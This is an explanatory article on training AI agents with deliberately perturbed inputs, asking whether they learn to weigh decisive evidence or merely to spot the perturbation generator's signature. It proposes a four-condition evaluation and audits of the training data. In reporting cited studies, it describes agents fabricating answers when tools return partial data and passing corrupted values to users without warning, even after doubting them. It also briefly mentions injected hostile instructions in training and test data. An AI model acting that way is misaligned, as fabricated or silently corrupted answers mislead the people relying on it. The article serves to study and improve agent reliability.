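# Do agents trained on perturbed inputs learn to use evidence, or to spot the perturbation?

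## How agents are trained on perturbed inputs

Perturbation training is meant to prepare AI agents for unreliable information. Developers deliberately damage some of the inputs an agent would normally read and train the agent on the damaged copies, usually alongside intact ones. Each change, such as deleting a record, falsifying a tool result or removing a premise, is called a perturbation. The generator that makes these changes may be a program, a language model or a person. Developers hope the agent will learn to check, ask or stop when the information it has does not justify the next action.

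### Agents, observations and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools, and customer service among the uses. For example, a hypothetical agent at an online shop may issue a refund only after the order record shows that the customer has returned the item. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, reads the record, and then issues or refuses the refund.

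Each of those steps involves a tool call, a structured command made up of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "look up order" with an order number. An observation is anything the agent reads during the task, such as the customer's message, the order record or an error from the database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The agent can't see the true state $s_t$, only an observation $o_t$ that depends on it. It chooses the next action $a_t$ from the history of observations and actions so far, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$.

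In the shop, the hidden state includes whether the parcel is back in the warehouse. The agent cannot see the warehouse, but it can see a return field in the order record. That field is the decisive evidence, meaning the information that settles whether the refund is justified. If a generator deletes the field, the parcel's location doesn't change, but the agent no longer has grounds to pay the refund.

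### Two ways to train

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines fine-tuning as adapting an already trained model by training it on additional data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the right next action for each history, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that action. For agents, the data are often records of successful runs by a stronger model. Each record is called a trajectory, and imitating it step by step is called behavioural cloning.

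Reinforcement learning doesn't use written answers. The model attempts the task, often many times in parallel, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. This difference matters for caution because supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write the cautious action into the data at the right point, while reinforcement learning needs a reward that favors it. An agent rewarded only for completed refunds will learn not to pause and ask.

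### Why developers want cautious acts

A cautious act is checking further, asking, stating an assumption or declining to act, instead of carrying out the action. Agents often fail to take one when they should. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, between 6 and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer asserted as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents mostly admitted failure when they were denied access outright, but the fabrication rate rose as high as 38% when faults returned partial data. An order record without its return field is an example of partial data.

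*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents notice perturbed inputs. In its motivating example, an outdated policy document leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund that current rules forbid. The study tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and legal work) and Toolathlon (work across software applications). Each task had a clean version and twelve perturbed ones, which removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools. Perturbation lowered average scores from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon.

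They then read all 30 runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had succeeded on the clean task and failed on the perturbed one. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned a possible problem. In 13, it accepted a corrupted value and used it in later reasoning and the final output. It did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that its input had been altered. One task asked how much enterprise value an acquisition would create. The correct answer was the difference between two valuation multiples, multiplied by the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or 5,871.6 million dollars. The generator had deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. The figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and the agent would also have received credit for asking. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.

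This audit covers only failures, all from a single model that Xu and colleagues picked for its large drop. It excludes runs in which the model noticed the damage and recovered, because those counted as successes. The audit shows what an unnoticed perturbation does to a run, but gives little information about how often agents notice perturbations in general.

Noticing a perturbation may not be enough. According to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents can openly question a tool result, even mention the correct value, and still give the user the corrupted answer without a warning. The training methods tried in that study helped only a little. Training should therefore target what the agent does after reading a doubtful observation, rather than whether it expresses doubt in its reasoning.

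### The procedure, step by step

Applied to the shop, perturbation training for caution would run as follows.

1. The developers collect records of tasks that ended well. In one of them the agent looked up an order, read that the item had come back, and issued the refund.
2. They run the generator over an observation in that record. Here it deletes the return field. Generators range from fixed rules to language models with a prompt; Zhou and colleagues use both, along with a third kind that intercepts a tool call while the agent is running and returns an error in place of the result.
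3. They change what counts as a good continuation, because the refund that followed in the original record no longer has support. For supervised fine-tuning they write a new next step, such as querying the warehouse log. For reinforcement learning they let the agent continue by itself and reward it for holding back.
4. They mix the damaged records with clean ones in which the refund remains the right action. Without these, an agent could score perfectly by never refunding anybody.
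5. They train on the mixture and test on tasks held out from training, some clean and some perturbed.

Published methods differ most at the third step. Many train the agent to finish the task despite perturbed inputs, which is not training caution in the strict sense. Two methods from 2026 show how such training works.

### R2V Agent: imitating an expert through the damage

In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) train small language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to take over routine work from large "teacher" models. They collect the teachers' runs on Python problems, household tasks in a text-only world and engineering tasks in a computer terminal, then replay each clean run under five random settings of a perturbation generator. On the Python problems, the generator inserts tool failures (HTTP errors, stale-cache markers and truncated responses) into the test runner's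 output. It also drops or reorders log lines, adds hostile instructions, and appends misleading code and error messages. On the terminal tasks, it produces only tool failures and missing observations, and 1,125 of the 3,750 runs are perturbed.

Training has two stages. The first is behavioural cloning on the successful runs, clean and perturbed together. In the second, the cloned model proposes several actions for the same situation $x$, and a verifier, here a hand-built scoring program, ranks them. Sometimes the teacher adds a recovery action of its own. The result is a set of pairs, each with a better action $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$, and training minimises the average over these pairs of

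$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The expression shrinks as the probability of the better action relative to the worse one rises under the model, compared with the frozen copy. This is direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

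Another term penalises the model for acting differently under two perturbations of the same hidden state. This makes sense when the perturbation removes an irrelevant log line. In the shop example, it would train the wrong behaviour, because the agent should pay only when the record has the return field, even though the parcel is in the warehouse in both cases.

R2V handles risk mostly through a separate router of about 10,000 parameters. At each step, the router estimates the probability that the small model will fail the task, and it passes risky steps to the teacher. On perturbed tests, adding the router to the trained small models raised the success rate from 91.9% to 94.3% on Python problems, from 64.6% to 98.2% on household tasks, and from 81.1% to 93.3% on terminal tasks. The teacher handled 0.6%, 41.7% and 33.9% of the steps, respectively.

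Hemadri and colleagues report no scores on clean tests and no scores for the small models before training. Their results therefore measure the router, which they present as the main contribution, but not what the perturbed data added. The set-up also affects how to interpret any such scores. The test tasks are new, but the same families of perturbation appear in training and testing. The verifier for the terminal tasks also strips out the "perturbation noise" before it looks for signs of success. A script can do this only if the inserted material has a recognisable form, which a model with billions of parameters can presumably learn to recognise too.

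### NoisyAgent: rewarding success under noise

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyAgent, a method that adds perturbations during reinforcement learning. It trains Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on service tasks in areas such as retail, airlines and delivery. A third language model generates the perturbations. Before the task starts, it can make the simulated user vague, self-contradictory or long-winded. During the task, it replaces some tool results with errors, truncated output, false information or clutter. The goal stays fixed, and the perturbations are meant to leave the task solvable.

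In NoisyAgent, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, some clean and some noisy. Training weights each attempt by its advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group. NoisyAgent computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for clean and noisy attempts. This compares each noisy attempt only with other noisy attempts, so its advantage is not lower merely because noise makes the task harder. Training starts with no noise. Whenever the success rates on clean and noisy attempts come within 0.05 of each other, the schedule makes the noise more severe and raises the share of noisy attempts, up to half of the total.

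The table gives average scores over four runs for the smaller model in three of the six domains. "Clean RL" is the same reinforcement learning algorithm without noise.

| Domain | Noisy test: untrained | Noisy test: clean RL | Noisy test: NoisyAgent | Clean test: untrained | Clean test: clean RL | Clean test: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 24.12 | 31.80 | 36.40 | 35.31 | 46.49 | 47.59 |
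| Airline | 23.00 | 32.50 | 38.00 | 27.00 | 37.50 | 40.00 |
| Delivery | 11.75 | 16.00 | 21.50 | 13.75 | 21.25 | 22.25 |

Adding noise during training raised scores in all six domains, by 1.25 to 5.5 points on the noisy tests and 0.5 to 2.5 points on the clean ones. Clean performance did not suffer as long as training included some clean attempts. When Chen and colleagues applied noise to every attempt, the delivery score fell to 13.25 on the noisy test and 14.75 on the clean one, barely above the untrained model. That result may not carry over to simpler settings. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single tool calls using only perturbed examples, and its clean accuracy (0.643) was about the same as when it was trained on clean data (0.638).

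The noisy tests come from the benchmark *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares eight authors with NoisyAgent and sorts noise into nearly the same categories. It uses a different noise generator, with a prompt tuned to make a strong reference agent fail. The test noise therefore differs from the training noise but is still related to it.

The model trained with NoisyAgent learned to finish tasks despite noise, and it too did not learn restraint. In one retail task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools threw intermittent errors. The untrained model gathered all the information it needed, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model filed both returns. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model solved under noise. The trained model also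 made fewer tool calls in noisy retail tasks, 11.4 against 13.9 for the untrained model. These results fit the reward, which is given for completing tasks that remain solvable.

An agent that must sometimes hold back needs training cases in which holding back is correct. Methods that aim to teach this include Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with a missing premise.

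### What the generator leaves behind

The shop's developers want that kind of training, so they run their generator over thousands of good refund records, and it deletes the return field from half of them. For the damaged half, the correct continuation is to query the warehouse log or ask a colleague. But an unintended quirk makes the generator leave the text "null" at the end of every record it damages, and intact records never end that way.

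Real generators differ widely in how visible their perturbations are. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instruct the language model that corrupts their tool results to make the corruption "OBVIOUS" to a human or AI reader. AgentPerturb's prompt contains the opposite instruction, "Leave no trace", and a list of banned telltale words such as "fake" and "injected". Such an instruction covers only the marks its author thought of, and a stray "null" is more likely to be a mark that nobody anticipated.

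After training, the refund agent makes almost no errors on held-out records from the same generator. It pays when the record is intact and withholds payment when the record is damaged. Every damaged record is missing the return field and ends with the word "null", so these results don't show whether the agent learned to respond to the missing field, the word "null", or both.

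## Two explanations of the same caution, and the four conditions that separate them

The "null" at the end of the shop's damaged records is a signature, a trace left by the generator that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in deployment. An agent shows evidence conditioning if its choice to act or hold back depends on the decisive evidence and not on the signature, and signature detection if the reverse is true.

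The difference matters once the agent serves real customers. Suppose a warehouse scanner goes offline and an order record reaches the agent without its return field. No generator altered this record, so it doesn't end in "null". An agent that uses the evidence will query the warehouse log, while one that detects the signature will pay the refund. Or suppose a software update makes every record end in "null". The signature-detecting agent will stop paying refunds, even to customers whose returns are documented. The shop's held-out test contains no records of either kind.

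### Why training does not favour the evidence

Machine-learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with this layout well, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the category, because it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on location, shape or pixel count all give the same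 answers on pictures like those in the training set, so testing on any number of such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned.

The refund agent's training data have the same defect. "Hold back if the return field is missing" and "hold back if the record ends in null" prescribe the same action on every training record, so they earn the same loss or reward. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next action. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for that action is $p-1$. If the model reaches $p = 0.99$ using only the "null", the slope is just $-0.01$, so further training does little to teach it about the return field. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove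 the problem. If the reward depends only on the final choice and every attempt in a group earns it, no attempt has an advantage over the others, whichever rule produced it.

Information theory gives a compact way to state the tie. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, apply it to robots that act on camera images and instructions. Let $d$ be the correct decision, $e$ the evidence and $s$ the shortcut cue. The mutual information $I(d;e)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $e$ reduces uncertainty about $d$. What the evidence adds for a model that already uses the cue is

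$$I(d;e\mid s) = I(d;e) - R, \qquad R = I(d;s) + I(d;e) - I(d;s,e).$$

$R$ is the redundancy, the information that cue and evidence share. In the shop, half of the records are damaged, so the correct decision carries one bit of uncertainty. The return field and the "null" each resolve that bit, and together they still resolve only one bit, so $R = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and $I(d;e\mid s) = 0$. Adding more records from the same generator would leave $I(d;e\mid s)$ at zero.

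When two rules fit the training data equally well, we can't infer from the data alone which one a model will learn. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that all had the form $(y-2,\; y+2) \rightarrow y$, so the model could add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second. They then tested it on inputs where the rules disagree, such as (17, 5), for which the answers are 19 and 3. The model used the first number in 65.3% of cases and the second in 34.7%. Starting each training example with a sentence that named the relevant number didn't make the model reliably learn the intended rule. Tested without that sentence, the model followed the intended rule in 54.2% of cases when the sentence had named the first number, and in 51.6% when it had named the second.

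How easily the model can pick out each cue seems to matter most. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. A target feature determined the label, and a spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, at first always accompanied it. They then replaced some of the training examples with sequences that had only the spurious feature. The equivalent in the shop would be intact records that end in "null". When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule with only 0.1% of the training examples replaced. When the target was "the first number equals the last", it failed even with a large share replaced.

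On grammar tasks, pretrained language models similarly needed fewer corrective examples the easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature. For some pairs, the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, and the models learned the target even though the two always occurred together in training. So a perfect correlation between signature and target in training doesn't prove that an agent has learned the signature.

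In the shop, a fixed string in a fixed place seems easier to learn than a missing field. A large model that already processes order records well may learn both just as easily, and only a test can show whether it does.

Reinforcement learning appears to share this tendency, judging by the title of *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to rate image quality from prompts containing a cue that correlated with the correct rating. On test prompts where the cue still matched, these models agreed with human ratings better than control models did, for all four cues tried. When the cue pointed the other way, they did worse than the controls. An ordinary test that preserves the correlation can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut, and can even produce higher scores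 for models that use one.

### The four conditions

Evidence and signature can each take two values, which gives four conditions. Let $e=1$ if the decisive evidence is missing or wrong and $e=0$ if it is sound. Let $s=1$ if the signature is present and $s=0$ otherwise. Let $w(e,s)$ be the rate of cautious acts in condition $(e,s)$.

| | No "null" ($s=0$) | Ends in "null" ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Return field present ($e=0$) | $w(0,0)$: in training and the usual test | $w(0,1)$: in neither |
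| Return field missing ($e=1$) | $w(1,0)$: in neither | $w(1,1)$: in training and the usual test |

An ideal agent has $w(0,0)=w(0,1)=0$ and $w(1,0)=w(1,1)=1$. Any cautious act in the top row is false caution, because the evidence there fully supports the refund. To fill the empty conditions, an evaluator needs sham perturbations, which carry the signature but keep the evidence intact. The evaluator also needs cases where the evidence is missing and the signature is absent, which can come from contrast sets and natural failures.

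The evidence effect $E$ is the change in the rate of cautious acts when the evidence goes from sound to missing, averaged over the two states of the signature. The signature effect $S$ does the same for the signature:

$$E = \tfrac12\big[w(1,0)-w(0,0) + w(1,1)-w(0,1)\big],$$

$$S = \tfrac12\big[w(0,1)-w(0,0) + w(1,1)-w(1,0)\big].$$

These are the main effects of a standard two-by-two factorial experiment. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines a main effect the same way, as the average of half the outcomes minus the average of the other half. Using the design to judge an agent's caution is this reference's proposal, not an established measure.

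Adding the two effects cancels $w(1,0)$ and $w(0,1)$, while subtracting them cancels the other two rates:

$$E + S = w(1,1)-w(0,0), \qquad E - S = w(1,0)-w(0,1).$$

The usual held-out test measures only the sum $E+S$. Suppose the agent holds back on 5% of intact records and 95% of damaged ones. Then $E+S=0.90$, but $E$ could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.95, depending on the two unmeasured rates. A larger test of the same kind would estimate the sum more precisely but would not narrow the range for $E$.

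The interaction $J$ shows whether the effect of the evidence depends on the signature:

$$J = \big[w(1,1)-w(0,1)\big] - \big[w(1,0)-w(0,0)\big].$$

The following four hypothetical agents would all get the same result on the usual test.

| Agent | $w(0,0)$ | $w(1,0)$ | $w(0,1)$ | $w(1,1)$ | $E$ | $S$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the evidence | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
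| B: follows the signature | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 |
| C: needs both | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| D: needs either | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

Losing the evidence raises agent A's caution by 0.85 whether or not the record ends in "null". For agent B, the "null" raises caution by the same amount. Agent C holds back reliably only when the return field is missing and the record also ends in "null". Despite its evidence effect of 0.45, it does as badly as agent B in the live shop, where no generator adds a "null", and pays on 90% of the records that lack a return field.

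Agent D has the same $E$ and $S$ as agent C but would be much safer. It catches 90% of the missing fields in the live shop, and it is falsely cautious only if a "null" turns up on a good record. If the signature never occurs in deployment, the relevant measure is $w(1,0)-w(0,0)$, which equals $E-J/2$. It is 0.85 for agents A and D and 0.05 for agents B and C. Evaluators should therefore report all four rates, not just the two averages.

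Averages can also hide differences between tasks. An agent that behaves like A on half its tasks and like B on the other half has $E=S=0.45$ and $J=0$. Partial dependence of some kind is common in practice. For example, in *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose needless web searches on one set of maths problems rose from 0.9% to 40.1% when a meaningless tag was present.

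Parts of this design have precedents. Lovering and colleagues divided their examples into the same four groups, but they studied classifiers, not agents. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots on combinations of task and visual cue that were absent from training, and counts how often the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. Liu and colleagues separately score edits that should leave a robot's action unchanged and edits that should change it. Their results show why task success is a poor measure of whether a robot uses evidence properly. Adding relabelled recordings of random and failed movements to the training data raised success from 42% to 56% on 50 real-robot cases, with a margin of about 14 points on each figure, but the score for proper use of visual evidence rose only from 0.28 to 0.29.

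Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, reach a related conclusion in a different way. They show that certifying which inputs a system uses takes a fixed minimum number of perturbations, which is always more than one. They applied three perturbations to each of three models that estimate physical quantities from video. They could not distinguish any model's behavior from that of the same model told to ignore the video.

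### What counts as a signature

$S$ has a clear meaning only if the feature behind it is a signature, such as the phrase "record altered for scenario 12", which only the generator writes. Other marks that a generator leaves can be evidence, because they are good reasons for caution. If the generator replaces an order record with a "service unavailable" error, the agent should hold back, as it should when the real database goes down.

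*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature would change the correct label, in an example that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both, because changing it doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary, since removing it can reverse the meaning, but it is rarely sufficient by itself.

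For agents, the test takes a realistic observation from deployment and changes only the suspect feature. If adding or removing the feature changes the right action in at least some contexts, the feature is evidence. It is a signature if the right action stays the same and the feature was associated with caution in training. In the current shop, "null" is a signature, but it would become evidence if the database started writing "null" wherever a transfer broke off.

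The same mark can contain both evidence and a signature of the generator. Suppose the generator writes its "service unavailable" errors in capitals, while the real database uses lower case. The error is still evidence, even though the capitals show that the generator produced it. An evaluator should therefore vary the capitalization and keep the error.

In harder cases, a cue is like the word "not" in that its effect depends on context. For example, a record might carry a notice that it is a cached copy from six hours ago. If the record already shows a completed return, the notice may not matter, but if it shows no return, the parcel may have arrived since, and the agent should look again. A good agent responds to the notice only in the second case, so treating the notice as a signature of the perturbation would count some correct behaviour against the agent.

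Training against such a mark can also do harm. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which are sometimes right. They compared four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. On questions the models got wrong without a hint, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models had learned to give hints less weight rather than to judge when a hint was right. This would have looked like a success if the evaluation had used only wrong hints.

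### Dependence on evidence is not proof of reasoning

A large $E$ shows that the agent's caution depends on the evidence or on something that changed with it in the test. Deleting the return field also shortens the record, so an agent that reacts to short records would score well too. Another agent might search for the field's exact name and fail if the shop renames it. Varying the edits can expose such rules, but only those the evaluator thinks to test.

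A small $E$ can also mislead. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from its ordinary evaluation data but on only 56.2% of those from a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also required grammar that was rare in training, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Similarly, an agent may fail to notice that a return field is missing because the evaluator's edit produced an unfamiliar kind of record.

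Asking the agent what it noticed doesn't show which explanation is right. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave language models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the track records had no effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time, and the swap completely reversed its choice. Written reasoning has a weakness too. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models skipped reasoning steps more often when the problem offered a shortcut.

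Looking inside the model can help, within limits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a case where a single internal recording distinguishes two systems that look the same in a behavioural test. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that several circuits and algorithms could explain the same behaviour. The four rates support a narrower claim about which changes in its observations make an agent hold back.

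## Checking the perturbed data for giveaways before training

Measuring the four rates requires a trained agent, but developers can catch many signatures before training by checking whether anything in the data other than the decisive evidence predicts when the agent should hold back. Most of the methods for this come from research on language datasets.

### Predicting the answer from half the question

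In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The answer depends on both sentences, so a model that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

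Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, whose premises come from a wider range of texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For false sentences, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping. Their true sentences tended to be short and general, and the ones that might be true were longer, often because they added a purpose or a cause. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors",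 and both "animal" and "outdoors" became giveaways for entailment.

A regularity like this, which predicts the label without being a reason for it, is a dataset artifact. Signatures are one kind of artifact. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of the input.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the check on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. For three of the ten, a program had built the hypotheses, much as a generator builds perturbed records for agents:

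- In FN+, the program replaced one word of the premise, either with a paraphrase or with a word that people had judged not to be one. The wrong words often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". The baseline scored 61.1% against 57.5% for the most common label. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, but only 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.
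- In DPR, the program replaced a pronoun with one of two nouns from the same sentence, the right one or the wrong one. Both usually fit the grammar, and the baseline scored 49.95%, no better than chance. With only 3,400 pairs, though, the baseline also had little to learn from.
- In SPR, the program filled templates such as "X was sentient", and the baseline scored 86.6% against 65.4%. Part of that success came from ordinary knowledge, since experts are sentient and campaigns are not. That knowledge stays valid outside the dataset.

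Many generators for agents are now language models, which can leave more clues than people do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A classifier that read only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets and 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. Two of Llama's giveaway words for neutral sentences, "Someone" and "catch", came from an example in the prompt. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the models' output, and newer models may vary their wording more. Still, the examples in a generator's prompt are an obvious place to look for giveaways.

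### The same check on agent data

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the check in four steps: choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model on the cut training set, and testing it on the cut test set.

In the shop, a damaged record has no return field, so a classifier that reads the whole record can correctly predict "hold back" from the evidence itself. Developers should delete the return field from every record, intact or damaged, before they train the classifier. If it still predicts the label, something else in the record reveals it. In the shop's data, the "null" would let it score 100%. If the generator had falsified the return date instead of deleting it, developers could keep the date but withhold the customer's request and the rest of the history,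 since a date by itself shouldn't reveal that it is false.

The classifier can start with features that are easy to compute, such as the record's length, number of fields, date format, timestamps and position in the run. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, for a similar audit of visual benchmarks. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows which features drive its predictions.

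They also fine-tune a language model on the questions without the images, and compare its scores on unseen questions before and after. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark built from templates, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7, so the questions gave away many answers. On the exam-style benchmark MMMU, the score barely moved (34.2 to 33.6), even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably by drawing on general knowledge. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning would also help with agent data, because a language model may already know that an order marked "lost in transit" is a poor candidate for a refund on return.

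Similar checks have already exposed large leaks in records of agents' work. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied runs in which a generator had injected one error and a model had to find the faulty step. They trained a word-counting classifier that scores each step without access to the task or the other steps. It found the error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8%. On 3,276 runs of a second system, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors. Reading a few records would probably not have exposed the leak, because the classifier gave its largest weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now", and deleting phrases that recurred in the faulty steps lowered its ALFAgent score only to 98.4%. Xu and Gao could not tell whether such words came from the injection or belonged to any plain statement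 of the mistake.

ALFAgent's runs had another giveaway, which could be detected without reading the text. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, because the generator resumed each run without reasoning after the injection.

A step's position can also give away the answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67 to 96% of the time. The rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, so its success came mostly from how people had assigned the labels. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores content. They choose that rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other to keep the comparison fair.

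The invented setting of a task can predict its label. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) built 12,536 synthetic runs, some of which contain instructions planted by an attacker. A single language model wrote both the attacked and the harmless runs, so a difference between writers could not reveal the label. But each run took place in a generated "world" with its own user, organisation and contacts, and looking up a world's most common training label correctly classified 86.1% of test runs. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that the same lookup was 86.9% accurate even when the test set contained only new tasks, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the most common label.

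*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an injected fault as evidence about an auditing method only if the fault passes five tests, one of which is that no rule based on how the data were built can find it easily. The first set of injected faults failed that test because each edit broke a regularity that held throughout the original records. In another part of the data, the permission an agent needed was always listed first, so a rule that used only the order identified all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

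### Testing one feature at a time

A partial-input baseline can show that the data leak the label without showing where. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a statistic for individual features, such as single words:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

For the shop, $n$ is the number of records that contain the feature, $\hat p$ is the share of those records that the generator perturbed, and $p_0$ is the share we would expect if the feature carried no information. The denominator is the standard deviation of $\hat p$ in that case. Suppose the generator perturbed half of all records, so $p_0 = 0.5$, and the token "N/A" appears in 400 records, 260 of them perturbed. Then $\hat p = 0.65$, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$, and $z = 0.15/0.025 = 6$.

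Among thousands of tokens, some will have a high $z$ by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. For the 28,000 words in SNLI and an error rate of 1%, the correction raises the cutoff from about 2.3 to about 5. The $z$ for "N/A" is well above that. If "N/A" had appeared in only 100 records with the same share perturbed, its $z$ would be 3, below the corrected cutoff.

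A high $z$ does not necessarily mean a large leak. A token that appears in 10,000 records, 5,250 of them perturbed, reaches $z = 5$ but is almost useless as a shortcut by itself. Small leaks can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the words with the lowest. They acknowledge that such inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in a sentence.

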